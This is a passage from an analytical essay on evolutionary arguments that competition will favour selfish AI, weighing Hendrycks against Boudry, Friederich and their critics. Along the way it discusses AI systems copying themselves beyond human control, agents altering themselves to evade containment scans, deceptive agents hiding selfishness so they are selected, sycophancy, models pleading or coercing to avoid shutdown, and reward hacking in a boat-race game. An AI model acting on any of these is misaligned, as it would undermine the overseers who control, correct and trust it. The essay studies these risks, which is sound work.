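In the example, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04. Dividing it by the average fitness of 1.1 gives 0.036, which matches the rise in average fitness from 1.100 to 1.136. The variance peaks when half the agents are lax and falls to zero when all of them are. Average fitness then stays at 1.5, no matter how hard the operators compete.

In the long run, the pace of change depends on how often new variants arrive. If operators copy agents every month but a laxer model appears only once a year, that model will have mostly replaced the others before the next one arrives, and faster copying would make little difference. Agents that change themselves could supply new variants every round, so selection might never run out of variants to act on.

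The source of variation also affects its direction. In Darwin's theory, as Levins and Lewontin present it, the forces that produce new variation operate independently of what the organism needs. Changes to AI systems usually have a purpose. If every developer managed to make each new model stricter than the last, competition could never produce an average laxer than the laxest existing model. Agents that rewrote their own rules whenever a rule got in the way would instead keep producing laxer variants. Developers do not always get the traits they aim for, though, and the Price equation can describe one way this happens.

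### Selection inside a single model

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to the training of one language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The population is every question-answer pair the model could produce. A pair's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer remains flattering whichever version of the model gives it, so the equation's second term is zero, and the whole change in how often the model flatters counts as selection among its answers.

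In the main test, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice sums that came with a hint from a supposed user. Training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not the model followed the hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect on it. With four possible answers, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Following hints spread in the other cases because it usually went with being right.

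Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and compare it with an experiment in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. A laxer attitude to rules could hitchhike in the same way if the highest-scoring answers in some round of training also tended to cut corners.

They also built a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, so that they could calculate both terms exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality score. A separate trait that earned no reward increased when it was positively correlated with quality and decreased when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not produce it. Training was again limited to a fixed menu, but a real language model has a vastly longer one. It gives some probability,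 however small, to a huge range of texts, so training can make a behaviour common even if it almost never appeared before.

The same event can therefore be selection at one level and inner change at another. When an agent tries several strategies and keeps the best, that is selection among its strategies but inner change in a comparison of whole agents. Frank explains that the equation allows for this because the change within each group can itself be split into a selection part and a remainder, and the split can be repeated at each lower level. Any claim about how much change is due to selection therefore has to specify a population. Natural-selection arguments about AI are mostly about whole systems competing for use, so in those arguments a model's training and an agent's learning belong in the equation's second term.

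### Hendrycks's use of the equation and the theorem

Hendrycks uses the Price equation for three purposes. One is to argue that Darwinian principles can apply outside biology, because the equation contains no reference to genetics or biology. This argument is sound, and Price wrote in 1972 that the mathematics covered selection in general.

Hendrycks also writes that the equation formally justifies each of the three Lewontin conditions. In one sense it does, because if agents don't vary, or all leave equally many successors, the covariance is zero, and if successors don't resemble their predecessors, the second term cancels the first. But the equation can't show that AI systems meet the conditions, or how strongly. Nor does it imply that selfish agents will spread, since it describes lax agents taking over when operators prefer them and dying out when operators prefer strict ones. Step 3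 of the argument, that selection favours selfish behaviour, needs evidence about which agents people and companies copy.

The third use concerns retention. Frank notes that the equation holds even if descendants are assigned to ancestors arbitrarily, so it doesn't require even similarity between one iteration and the next, which Hendrycks gives as its only requirement. But similarity determines how much of selection's effect survives. Animal breeders calculate the response to selection by multiplying the difference between the chosen parents and the whole population by heritability. In the invented example, exact copying keeps all 7.3 points. If the copies kept only a tenth of the difference between lax and strict agents, and nothing else changed, selection would move the lax share by 0.7 points per round. Hendrycks is right that any similarity satisfies the condition, but the prediction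 that selection will dominate AI development depends on a high degree of similarity.

The equation also clarifies the stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix. Freedom from developmental bias roughly means that the changes between agents and their successors average to zero. In the example they don't, because strict copies turn lax but no lax copies turn strict. The covariance alone cannot show that a trait is partly responsible for its link with fitness. On Belyaev's farm, for example, floppy ears had a positive covariance with breeding success, although he chose the foxes only for tameness.

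Fisher's theorem does little to support Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems will vary. Only variation in fitness that successors inherit makes selection faster. A thousand agents with different names and tones of voice would not speed it up if they were all equally likely to be copied. The theorem also starts from variation that already exists, so it gives no reason to expect more. Hendrycks adds that a varied population will be more adaptable and so will tend to spread more, but that claim is about competition between whole populations and would need its own evidence.

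He also expects evolutionary pressure to be intense if AI systems adapt rapidly. Rapid adaptation inside agents enlarges the second term. It strengthens selection only if the agents adapt differently, the differences affect how many successors they leave, and the successors inherit them. If a thousand agents all learned the same skill overnight, they would change a great deal, but the change would create no new differences among them for selection to act on.

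### What the equation cannot show

The Price equation is an identity, true of any population because of how it defines its terms. The biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have criticised it for this. Van Veelen and his co-authors compared it with the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Frank, who had himself called the equation a tautology, replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting things in a more useful form, and that the Price equation separates selection from everything else.

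Both sides can be right about AI. Separating selection from inner change exposes a real ambiguity in the argument for selfish systems, but the equation can't forecast anything until someone supplies the fitnesses and the rate of inner change. The settled share of 10% came from assuming that both would stay the same in every round. Soubki and colleagues likewise say of their own work that the equation can account for changes between two stages of training but cannot predict the next stage. In the hint experiment, their estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where following every wrong hint would score about 1. The equation is an identity and always holds, so this close match shows that their sampling was accurate but doesn't test a theory of training.

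The division between the two terms is also partly a matter of convention. Frank gives another version, which the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers, where the second term is the average inner change without weighting by fitness. In the example with 5% inner change, this version gives 6.9 points for selection and 4.0 for inner change, instead of 7.3 and 3.6. When copies do not resemble their originals at all, the usual version gives 7.3 points for selection, which inner change cancels, while the alternative gives zero for both. Frank sees uses for each version, so a claim that selection caused two-thirds of some change means little without the formula used to calculate it.

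Applying the equation to real agents would require records of which earlier agent each new one came from, how many successors each left, and how lax each was by the same test in every round. An agent might combine one company's model with another's instructions and notes from a third. Frank's definitions allow for this by assigning each ancestor a fraction of the descendant, but an analyst would still have to choose the fractions. What the test measures can also change. When Soubki and colleagues tracked features of a model's internal activity, they trained only the later layers so that the part they were measuring could not change. Otherwise, a different reading might have meant either that the trait had changed or that the model now stored it differently.

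Even perfect records of fitness would not show how an agent came to be copied. An agent with 1.5 successors has the same $w$ whether a manager chose to copy it or it copied itself onto other computers.

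## Who controls copying is a separate question

Copying is controlled if people decide which variants to copy and which to withdraw, and uncontrolled if variants spread by their own success without such decisions. Boudry and Friederich base most of their reply to Hendrycks on this difference. They start from an account of natural selection on which a process can be more or less Darwinian.

### Darwinian spaces

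Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher behind the stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix, set out that account in a 2009 book. O'Connor (2012), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review that shares the book's title, explains what he thought was wrong with short definitions such as the Lewontin conditions. They try to cover every real case of natural selection and also to describe a mechanism whose workings are easy to see, and one formula can't do both well. Godfrey-Smith instead gives each population a position in a "Darwinian space". Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, sit in one corner. Marginal cases sit further away because they score low on at least one of the space's dimensions. He lists five:

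- **Fidelity of heredity** is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Abundance of variation** is how much the individuals differ.
- **Competition** is how far one individual's reproduction comes at another's expense.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape** is high if a small change in a trait makes only a small difference to fitness.
- **Dependence on intrinsic character** is high if success comes from an individual's own traits, such as the length of its limbs, and low if it comes from accidents such as lightning.

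In a set of reviews (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) of the book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what happens at low values. With low fidelity, useful traits disappear faster than they can accumulate. On a rugged landscape, a population gets stuck with a poor design because no path of small improvements leads to a better one. If success doesn't depend on intrinsic character, selection is no better than chance.

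Godfrey-Smith called his list "obviously incomplete". When Boudry and Friederich apply it to AI, they add horizontal transmission (the passing of traits between contemporaries) and direction by intelligent agents.

### Where AI development falls

How faithfully AI systems are copied depends on which step counts as reproduction. Copies of a fixed model's weights are usually exact, so there is no variation for selection to act on, whereas the next model a developer trains may differ from the last in many ways at once. Paradigm cases of natural selection fall between these, with faithful copying and occasional mutations. Agents that passed on their memory files with a few changed notes would be closer to the paradigm cases than agents that rewrote most of their memory every day.

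The size of changes matters because a designer can jump to a distant solution that small steps would never reach. This makes AI development less Darwinian but more inventive. Smoothness is harder to judge because two landscapes could have the same average smoothness even though selection would work differently on each. O'Connor gives the example of one landscape that is moderately rugged throughout and another that is half flat and half very rugged. An agent's instructions may be like the second, because most edits to them have no important effect and a few have large effects.

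The argument also depends on which individuals make up the population. A company may run thousands of identical copies of a fixed model, and start or stop them as demand changes. Which copy stops depends on how busy its server is, not on the copy's intrinsic character. Godfrey-Smith describes the cells of an animal's body in a similar way. A cell in the line that produces eggs may leave descendants in the animal's offspring, while a skin cell does not, because of where each cell is rather than any intrinsic superiority. He calls this loss of Darwinian character "de-Darwinizing". Dennett notes that cancer partly reverses it, since cancerous cells compete with their neighbours again. If thousands of hosted agents changed themselves in different ways, they too would regain differences that selection could act on. But they would closely resemble cancer only if they also escaped the company's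 control over how many copies of each to run.

Intrinsic character matters more in competition between rival models. A better model tends to win customers, although a lower price or being the default on a phone can outweigh quality.

Horizontal transmission is common in AI. Paradigm cases of evolution form a branching tree, but AI companies borrow from competitors, and Boudry and Friederich expect innovations to spread especially freely where developers publish their models. They argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled. But horizontal transmission isn't reassuring. Bacteria also depart from the branching tree, and they adapt very well to human countermeasures. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that they become resistant to antibiotics by acquiring genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved.

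Traits may also change as they pass between agents. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that models of human culture have neglected the constructive side of transmission, in which people rebuild an idea when they take it up. An agent does something similar if it reads another's note and works out for itself how the advice applies to a different job.

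Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Designers can direct the process by aiming variation at a goal and by choosing among the results. Boudry and Friederich think the choice among results matters more, because intelligent selectors would still determine which traits spread even if every new variant arose at random.

There is no agreed way to add these dimensions up. When critics press Godfrey-Smith on measurement, he falls back on scores of high, intermediate and low, and he presents the space as an aid to thinking. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which examines the same problem for culture, concludes that people can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to fit, and that the useful question is whether the comparison helps. For the argument about selfish AI, the comparison helps only if the dimension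 in question affects whether selfishness spreads, as control over copying does.

### Domestication

Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who choose animals methodically. He then discussed "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed, before turning to selection in nature. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the Lewontin conditions hold. But they accuse him of switching definitions, because his predictions of selfishness rely on what blind selection does to wild animals.

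Biologists most often define a domesticated population as one in which people decide which animals breed. If the animals regain control of their breeding, they have gone feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most choose their own mates. In dogs, human control has strongly selected against aggression towards people, because owners have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding.

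Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs and keep the best, but people start the process, set its limits and can stop it.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army that selected its AI systems for lethality would still control their reproduction, just as breeders have produced dogs for fighting. Domestication means that whoever controls reproduction shapes the population to their own preferences, which may be bad.

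Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people select AI systems and hides its selfishness so that they will select it. People would still control copying, but they would be choosing on false information. Boudry and Friederich accept that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the story assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. In a Darwinian version, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks's argument, but a deceptive agent that arose in some other way would still threaten the breeder's control.

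AI systems that began copying themselves without supervision would be feral. Boudry and Friederich add that such systems could evolve only "if there also is a source of variation", so on their account losing control of copying isn't enough to start evolution. Feral animals also differ from wild ones. A reader commenting on Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people bred their ancestors. AI systems that escaped would likewise start with the traits their developers had given them. How long those traits lasted would depend partly on whether the systems could change.

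### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a very similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, humans in a "breeder" scenario "impose fitness criteria and control reproduction". In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. A passage that Boudry quotes describes the fitness functions of an ecosystem as "emergent, rather than human-determined". One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

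The three scientists nevertheless think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. According to Boudry, their main objection is that breeders select animals for superficial traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which narrows the gap in cognitive capacity that makes control possible. The claim about animals is too strong, since dog breeders have selected for obedience. But no breeder has produced an animal more intelligent than its owner, so domestication doesn't test what the three fear most.

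Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich presume centralised control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select among the versions. They think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central programme, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all lineages will converge on one selfish type.

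Each side has a different kind of control in mind. A medieval farmer could choose which seed to sow but couldn't stop the next village from sowing a variety that had turned out badly. Boudry is right that this kind of selection is not blind, because a person chooses at each step, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are also right that nobody can stop a harmful variant everywhere. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian research institute, they recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", a standard that most domestication in history would not have met.

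### Crossing the two distinctions

Domestication, ferality, breeders and ecosystems are all ways of describing who selects. A company can control which agents it copies even if the agents wrote their own differences, and it can lose control of a model that never changes. The two distinctions therefore produce four cases:

| | Controlled copying | Uncontrolled copying |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed models** | Customers choose a commercial model over its rivals, and its developer can withdraw it | People copy a model with published weights so widely that nobody can recall it |
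| **Self-changing agents** | Agents rewrite their own code, and human-made tests determine which ones stay in the running | Agents change themselves and copy themselves onto other computers without permission |

In the commercial case, customers and the developer share control over copying. A customer who renews a subscription probably isn't trying to shape future models, so this kind of selection is closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to methodical breeding. The copying still counts as controlled because people make the choices and the developer can end the model's use.

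The published model is a borderline case of people losing control over copying. Somebody decides on every download, but no one can withdraw all the copies. A fixed model that copied itself from computer to computer would be a clearer case. In both cases, the copies add no new variants however far they spread, so selection can act only on the variants that already exist.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code, while benchmarks chosen by people largely determine which agents produce offspring. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it domesticated because none of its agents reproduces on its own in the wild. The disagreement narrows if variation and selection are considered separately, since the system has moved towards AI-made variation while people still control selection.

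Only agents that both change and copy themselves fully fit the ecosystem scenario, because no person would need to approve either the changes or the copies.

Some of the safeguards that Rana and Singh propose for evolvable AI concern control of copying, and others concern the source of variation. Forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised would protect human control of copying. Lineage records for instructions, memory and tools would show where new variants came from. Requiring variants to be signed and revocable would partly serve both purposes, because a signature identifies a variant and revocation withdraws it. A developer of fixed models could easily satisfy the record-keeping rule and still be unable to recall weights it had published.

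### Does self-change weaken control?

An agent can change a great deal without gaining the ability to copy itself. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Starting another copy requires something else, such as the password to a cloud account or permission to launch programs. Rana and Singh therefore assess an agent's means of replication separately from its means of variation.

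AI systems can also copy themselves outside human control without changing themselves. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They grant that this is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Exact copies would have to start varying before that happened.

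Still, self-change is likely to make copying harder to control. An agent that can edit its own code might add the ability to replicate. Open Forum reports that *Evolvable AI* treats this as a serious possibility, and that a language model could predict which functions it needed to copy itself and survive, then find suitable code and incorporate it. A developer can check a fixed model for this ability before release, but would have to keep checking a self-changing agent or deny it the permissions it would need to replicate.

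Self-change also means that people know less about what they are copying. Müller and colleagues argue that human-controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing the genetics. But a dog's genes stay the same after a breeder chooses it, whereas a self-changing agent may soon differ from the variant that people tested.

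The difference matters most when people try to remove unwanted copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, because the survivors are those that can resist the treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 stray copies are running and each sweep finds 99% of them. If the copies are identical and the sweeps miss some only by chance, about 100 remain after one sweep and one after two. Now suppose that 20 of the original copies had altered themselves so that the scan couldn't recognise them. They would make up a sixth of the survivors after the first sweep and almost all of them after the second. A mixed population of fixed models could produce the same result if one of them already evaded the scan. But defenders who learned to recognise that model would not face new versions of it, whereas self-changing agents could keep producing new versions.

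A developer can also lose control of copying first and of variation later. After it publishes a fixed model's weights, any user can attach a memory and tools that let the resulting agent revise its own instructions. This takes only a user who wants a more capable assistant, not an escape or a hostile agent. The agent still might not copy itself, so its changes could end when that user switched it off.

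Self-change and uncontrolled copying are separate, but each can make the other more likely. How much more likely depends on factors such as what the agent is allowed to run, who pays for its computers, and whether anyone can revoke its access.

### When an AI designs the change

Boudry and Friederich apply their point about foresight to AI systems as well as to engineers. If a system improved itself according to explicit criteria, it would decide which new features to develop, keep or discard. They see no reason to call this blinder than selection by human breeders. They suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would refuse to leave their development to the "bumbling process" of natural selection.

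This classification is consistent. An edit that an agent makes because it predicts the effect is as directed as the same edit by a programmer, and a poor prediction makes either one closer to trial and error. But a process can be less Darwinian than biological evolution and also faster. Writers more worried about evolvable AI also stress this directedness, but draw the opposite lesson. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) calls systems that could direct their own evolution potentially "super-evolutionary".

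Domestication is reassuring because breeders used their foresight to serve human purposes. Dog breeders, for example, selected for obedience because they wanted obedient dogs. An AI system that planned its own successors would also be selecting non-blindly, but it would select for its own aims, which might be usefulness to people or its own continued operation.

Agents that plan their own changes also don't necessarily control how the population changes. Ten self-changing agents might each plan their edits carefully, with nine deciding to stay easy to switch off and one deciding not to. If that one lasts longer and makes more copies, its type spreads, although none of the ten planned the resulting mix. Boudry and Friederich recognise a similar effect among companies, whose separate decisions can produce an outcome that none of them intended. Their picture of AI systems as masters of their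 own fate fits a single system that controls all its successors. Among several rivals, however intelligent, natural selection would continue unless they could agree on which of them to copy or one could impose its choice on the rest.

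## Would competition among fixed models favour selfish ones?

Selection can change a population of AI models even if no deployed model ever changes itself. Developers train models, customers add standing instructions, and each variant keeps the same weights and rules until somebody replaces it. Some variants still become more common than others, because people buy, renew, recommend and cancel them at different rates. Whether selfish models spread depends on which traits make people keep a model, and on whether selfishness comes with those traits.

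### Five reasons why a model might spread

Hendrycks draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait because it helps each of them, as with eyes and camouflage. He suggests that AI systems might converge on being useful, appearing useful, protecting themselves and seeking power. His story of delegation adds weak side-constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law". Adopters would respond to these traits in quite different ways.

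People would knowingly choose a model that is really useful. Hendrycks points out that companies keep improving products that sell well and that competitors imitate them, as TikTok's rivals did with short videos. The same would happen with a model that writes better code. On his broad definition, a model that puts programmers out of work counts as selfish. But this model is selfish only in the sense that it does its job well, which gives no reason to expect it to resist being replaced.

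Adopters would mistakenly choose models that only appear useful. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be true. When those people are wrong, developers reward answers that repeat the error, which can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Customers then make similar errors when they decide whether to renew.

Whether competition favours a flattering model over an honest one can depend on how many customers discover the flattery. Suppose, hypothetically, that each model starts with half the market. Each month 90% of the honest model's users renew and 95% of the flattering model's do, and new customers choose between the models in the same proportions as those who renewed. After a year the flattering model has 66% of the market. If audits also expose the flattery each month to one in ten of the users who would otherwise have renewed,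 and those users cancel, its renewal rate drops to 85.5% and its share after a year is only 35%. The honest model gains share once audits reach a little over 5% of these users a month.

Few customers would choose a model for being hard to switch off. They would let it run their billing because that is convenient, and discover how hard it is to remove only when they tried. Hendrycks also imagines models that argue that an easy off-switch makes them unreliable, make users depend on them for basic needs, or plead "please don't turn me off". Some people would protect a model that pleaded, whether or not it was sentient, but an office manager would probably cancel it.

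With fixed models, though, entanglement in a customer's systems protects the product's place there more than it protects the model behind it. A developer can put new weights behind the same product name, and the new model takes over the billing whether or not it is as stubborn as the old one. Affection may protect the model itself, because users who are fond of its manner notice when it changes.

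Whether adopters would accept a power-seeking model depends on how it gets power. Many would knowingly give a capable model access to a bank account because, as Hendrycks says, an agent with more resources is better at achieving its creator's goals. He also imagines agents that coerce users into keeping them. Customers who noticed the coercion would reject such an agent if they still could. Hendrycks warns in his appendix that hoarding power can lower fitness. An agent that shares resources with others like it may do better than one that keeps everything, and elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where there are no predators.

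Weak side-constraints are the best case for Hendrycks, because some customers would want them with full knowledge of what they were getting. One version of his lax rule lets the agent risk getting caught if the fines don't exceed the profits. A customer who reasons in this way prefers the lax model when

$$g>pL$$

where $g$ is the extra profit it brings in a month, $p$ the chance that its misconduct comes to light that month, and $L$ what the customer then loses. Let the extra profit be $1,000 and the chance 1%. If exposure costs $50,000, the expected loss is $500 and the customer chooses the lax model. If it costs $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the customer rejects it. A customer who wrongly believes the chance to be 0.25% would still choose it, by mistake.

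The formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless courts or regulators make it part of $L$. A market can therefore favour models that hurt third parties even when every buyer is well informed. This fits Hendrycks's broad sense of selfishness but not Boudry and Friederich's narrower one, which requires the system's own continued existence to be among its unconditional goals. For example, a model that breaks the law for its employer may still let the employer shut it down.

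### Cowen's demand for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. Cowen put Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom above 80% and asked what justified announcing such a figure.

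Cowen wanted any model to allow for people copying and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least early on. He doesn't look for ruthlessness in his own employees and research assistants, but he concedes that how much of it people want in the agents that work for them varies with context, and he wonders whether finance bots will be the ones to end the world. In the formula above, the demand for ruthlessness depends on how many customers face a large $g$ and a small $pL$, which nobody in the exchange has estimated.

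He also wanted the model to include principal-agent contracts, in which a principal hires an agent whose effort it cannot observe and ties the agent's pay to results. If the agent is indifferent to risk, such a contract can get the best possible work out of it. An agent that dislikes risk will do somewhat less, because the principal has to protect it from bad luck, which weakens its incentive.

Cowen applies the contract to the AI system itself. But a bonus cannot change a fixed model's weights, so the supplier responds to it instead. Suppose a careful model succeeds at 90% of jobs and a careless one at 60%, and the careful one costs the supplier $10 more per job to run. With a $40 bonus for each success, the careful model earns the supplier an average of $12 more per job in bonuses, so the supplier provides it. With a $30 bonus, it earns only $9 more, so the supplier provides the careless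 one. Such contracts could steer the population of models without anyone understanding their weights. But the bonus depends on success as the customer measures it, so a supplier would earn just as much from a model whose output convinces the customer that an unfinished job is done.

Cowen was unimpressed by Hendrycks's evidence that incentives go wrong. In one example, a dog in Paris got steak for saving a drowning child, then began pushing children into the Seine. In another, a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi led people to breed them, though Cowen thinks this story is probably false. Hendrycks has a better example from machine learning. An AI agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game circled the same three targets indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire, because that scored more than finishing the race. This shows that a developer can select for a behaviour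 without wanting it, but not which behaviours customers would then reward.

Harris's mathematical model, published three years after Cowen's post, is about AI programs that design their own successors. It does not show which fixed models would succeed in a market of human buyers.

### Reciprocity and kinship

Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that make animals help one another would protect people even if buyers didn't. In direct reciprocity, one party helps another and expects a return when they meet again. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, because others are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. Both can work through habit or inherited tendency, without conscious calculation.

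Suppose that a favour leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and that a returned favour is worth 3 units. The giver gains on average from helping if the chance of a return is above one in three. If the other party can offer only half a unit, the giver loses by helping, however reliable the other party is. Hendrycks expects people to have similarly little to offer AI systems far more capable than they are. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to give them.

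When people control copying, however, they can reward a model by renewing its contract or ordering more copies, and this doesn't depend on their intelligence. Even if a fixed model were far better than its customers at every task, it would still spread only through their decisions. Reciprocity can therefore last as long as people control copying, however large the gap in ability becomes. This protection is limited because customers reward what they notice and like, which may differ from what is good for them, and people who are not customers cannot influence a model's spread in this way.

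Kin selection offers people no such protection. The condition for it, known as Hamilton's rule, is

$$rb>c$$

where $r$ is relatedness, $b$ the benefit to the recipient and $c$ the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the threshold the wrong way round, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it has to be smaller. His conclusion survives the slip. If $r$ between a model and a person is close to zero, no ordinary benefit to the person is large enough. People are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, he adds, and would not want AI systems to treat them as they treat cows.

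He also expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another. Two copies of a fixed model are identical, so $r$ is 1, but selection can favour help between them only if the help leads to more copies. Most help doesn't when a company sets the number of copies according to demand. But a model that helps a business choose its software might recommend products built on the same model, and if the business took the advice without comparing alternatives, the bias would spread. The business would again be choosing by mistake, and it could guard against this by asking a rival model as well.

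Hendrycks himself places more hope in incentives, built-in consciences and institutions. Boudry and Friederich think that the incentives already point towards safe behaviour.

### Buyers who want docility

Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that show signs of deceit or dominance-seeking. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted in 2015 that a system that didn't do what people wanted would be "severely unfit and soon die out". In terms of the Price equation, the dispute is about the covariance between how selfish a model is and how widely it is used. Hendrycks expects this covariance to be positive. Boudry and Friederich expect it to be zero or negative, as long as profit, customer satisfaction, safety rules and regulation set the criteria for selection.

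They offer two industries as evidence that competition doesn't have to reduce safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care strongly about safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate every accident. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, costly settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although early critics predicted that rival operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged have also fallen over the decades.

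Airline passengers demand safety because they would die in a crash. Customers put less pressure on nuclear plants, because the people at risk from a reactor are mostly its neighbours, and electricity customers can't tell which reactor supplied their power. Reactor safety therefore has to come largely from regulators and liability law, both of which Boudry and Friederich include in their conditions. A model that deceives its own user is like an unsafe airline, since the customer is the one harmed. But customers alone would not correct a model that breaks the law on its user's behalf, which is more like an unsafe reactor.

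Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than either industry. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, and engineers can analyse each one, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in countless ways that nobody has listed. But they argue that wide use also brings wide testing, so many different human requirements will shape each model, and they see no reason why these would together select for selfishness. That is plausible, but selfishness could still persist without being favoured if no test selects against it.

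AI systems are also much more opaque to their makers than aircraft are. Boudry and Friederich answer that opacity was normal for most of the history of breeding, and that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again. They argue that people who don't understand the mechanism are still selecting for what they want. But the potatoes still poisoned people, so the comparison is a stronger argument against a drift towards selfishness than against harm.

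In his appendix, Hendrycks anticipated an appeal to human choice. He repeats that less careful developers can still build selfish models, and warns that once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

### Many selectors with different wishes

Boudry replied to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that breeders are still breeders even when there are many of them and they don't coordinate. The three also argue, in a passage Boudry quotes, that selection acts at several stages of a model's life. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement or for getting past content filters, an attacker may select for offensive capability, and the market may select for early release. The later stages could reintroduce selfish traits that the company had removed.

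Boudry accepts that this may happen but denies that it is blind selection. People who choose a model because it keeps users scrolling are breeding it for their own purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm comes from human intentions. This answers the claim that nobody is choosing, but it does less to address the worry that harmful models will become common, because deliberately designed cigarettes still made smokers ill.

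The variety of selectors, which reassures Boudry, helps only where buyers disagree. A bank, a hospital and a games studio might want very different skills from their models but all dislike interruptions, so a model that skips a few requests for permission could win in all three places. Shared preferences can favour docility as well as laxness. Dog breeds differ enormously in size and shape, but owners of most breeds have wanted an animal that doesn't bite people, so most breeds share that trait.

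The trade-off between utility and controllability that Müller and colleagues describe is a likely source of such a shared preference. If an agent asks for approval twenty times a day and each request takes five minutes, someone spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. Customers can see that lost time on the first morning, but they see the benefit only when an approval prevents a disaster.

### Selection for ability

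Nearly every buyer also wants a more capable model, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that this demand will make models harder to control. Boudry replies that developers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and programs that now far outplay any grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance can come only from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

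The chess example shows that ability can grow enormously without such a desire. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so extra skill gives it no influence over whether its owner deletes it. An agent with access to email and a company's servers has more ways to affect that decision, and greater ability would make it better at using them. Whether it would try depends on where its behaviour comes from, and Boudry's two routes leave out ordinary training. He accepts elsewhere in the essay that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive. Learning this way requires neither a programmer's intention nor a long history of selection.

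### What outward tests can miss

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his earlier essay. In a reply published with it, Müller and colleagues warned that tests of outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.

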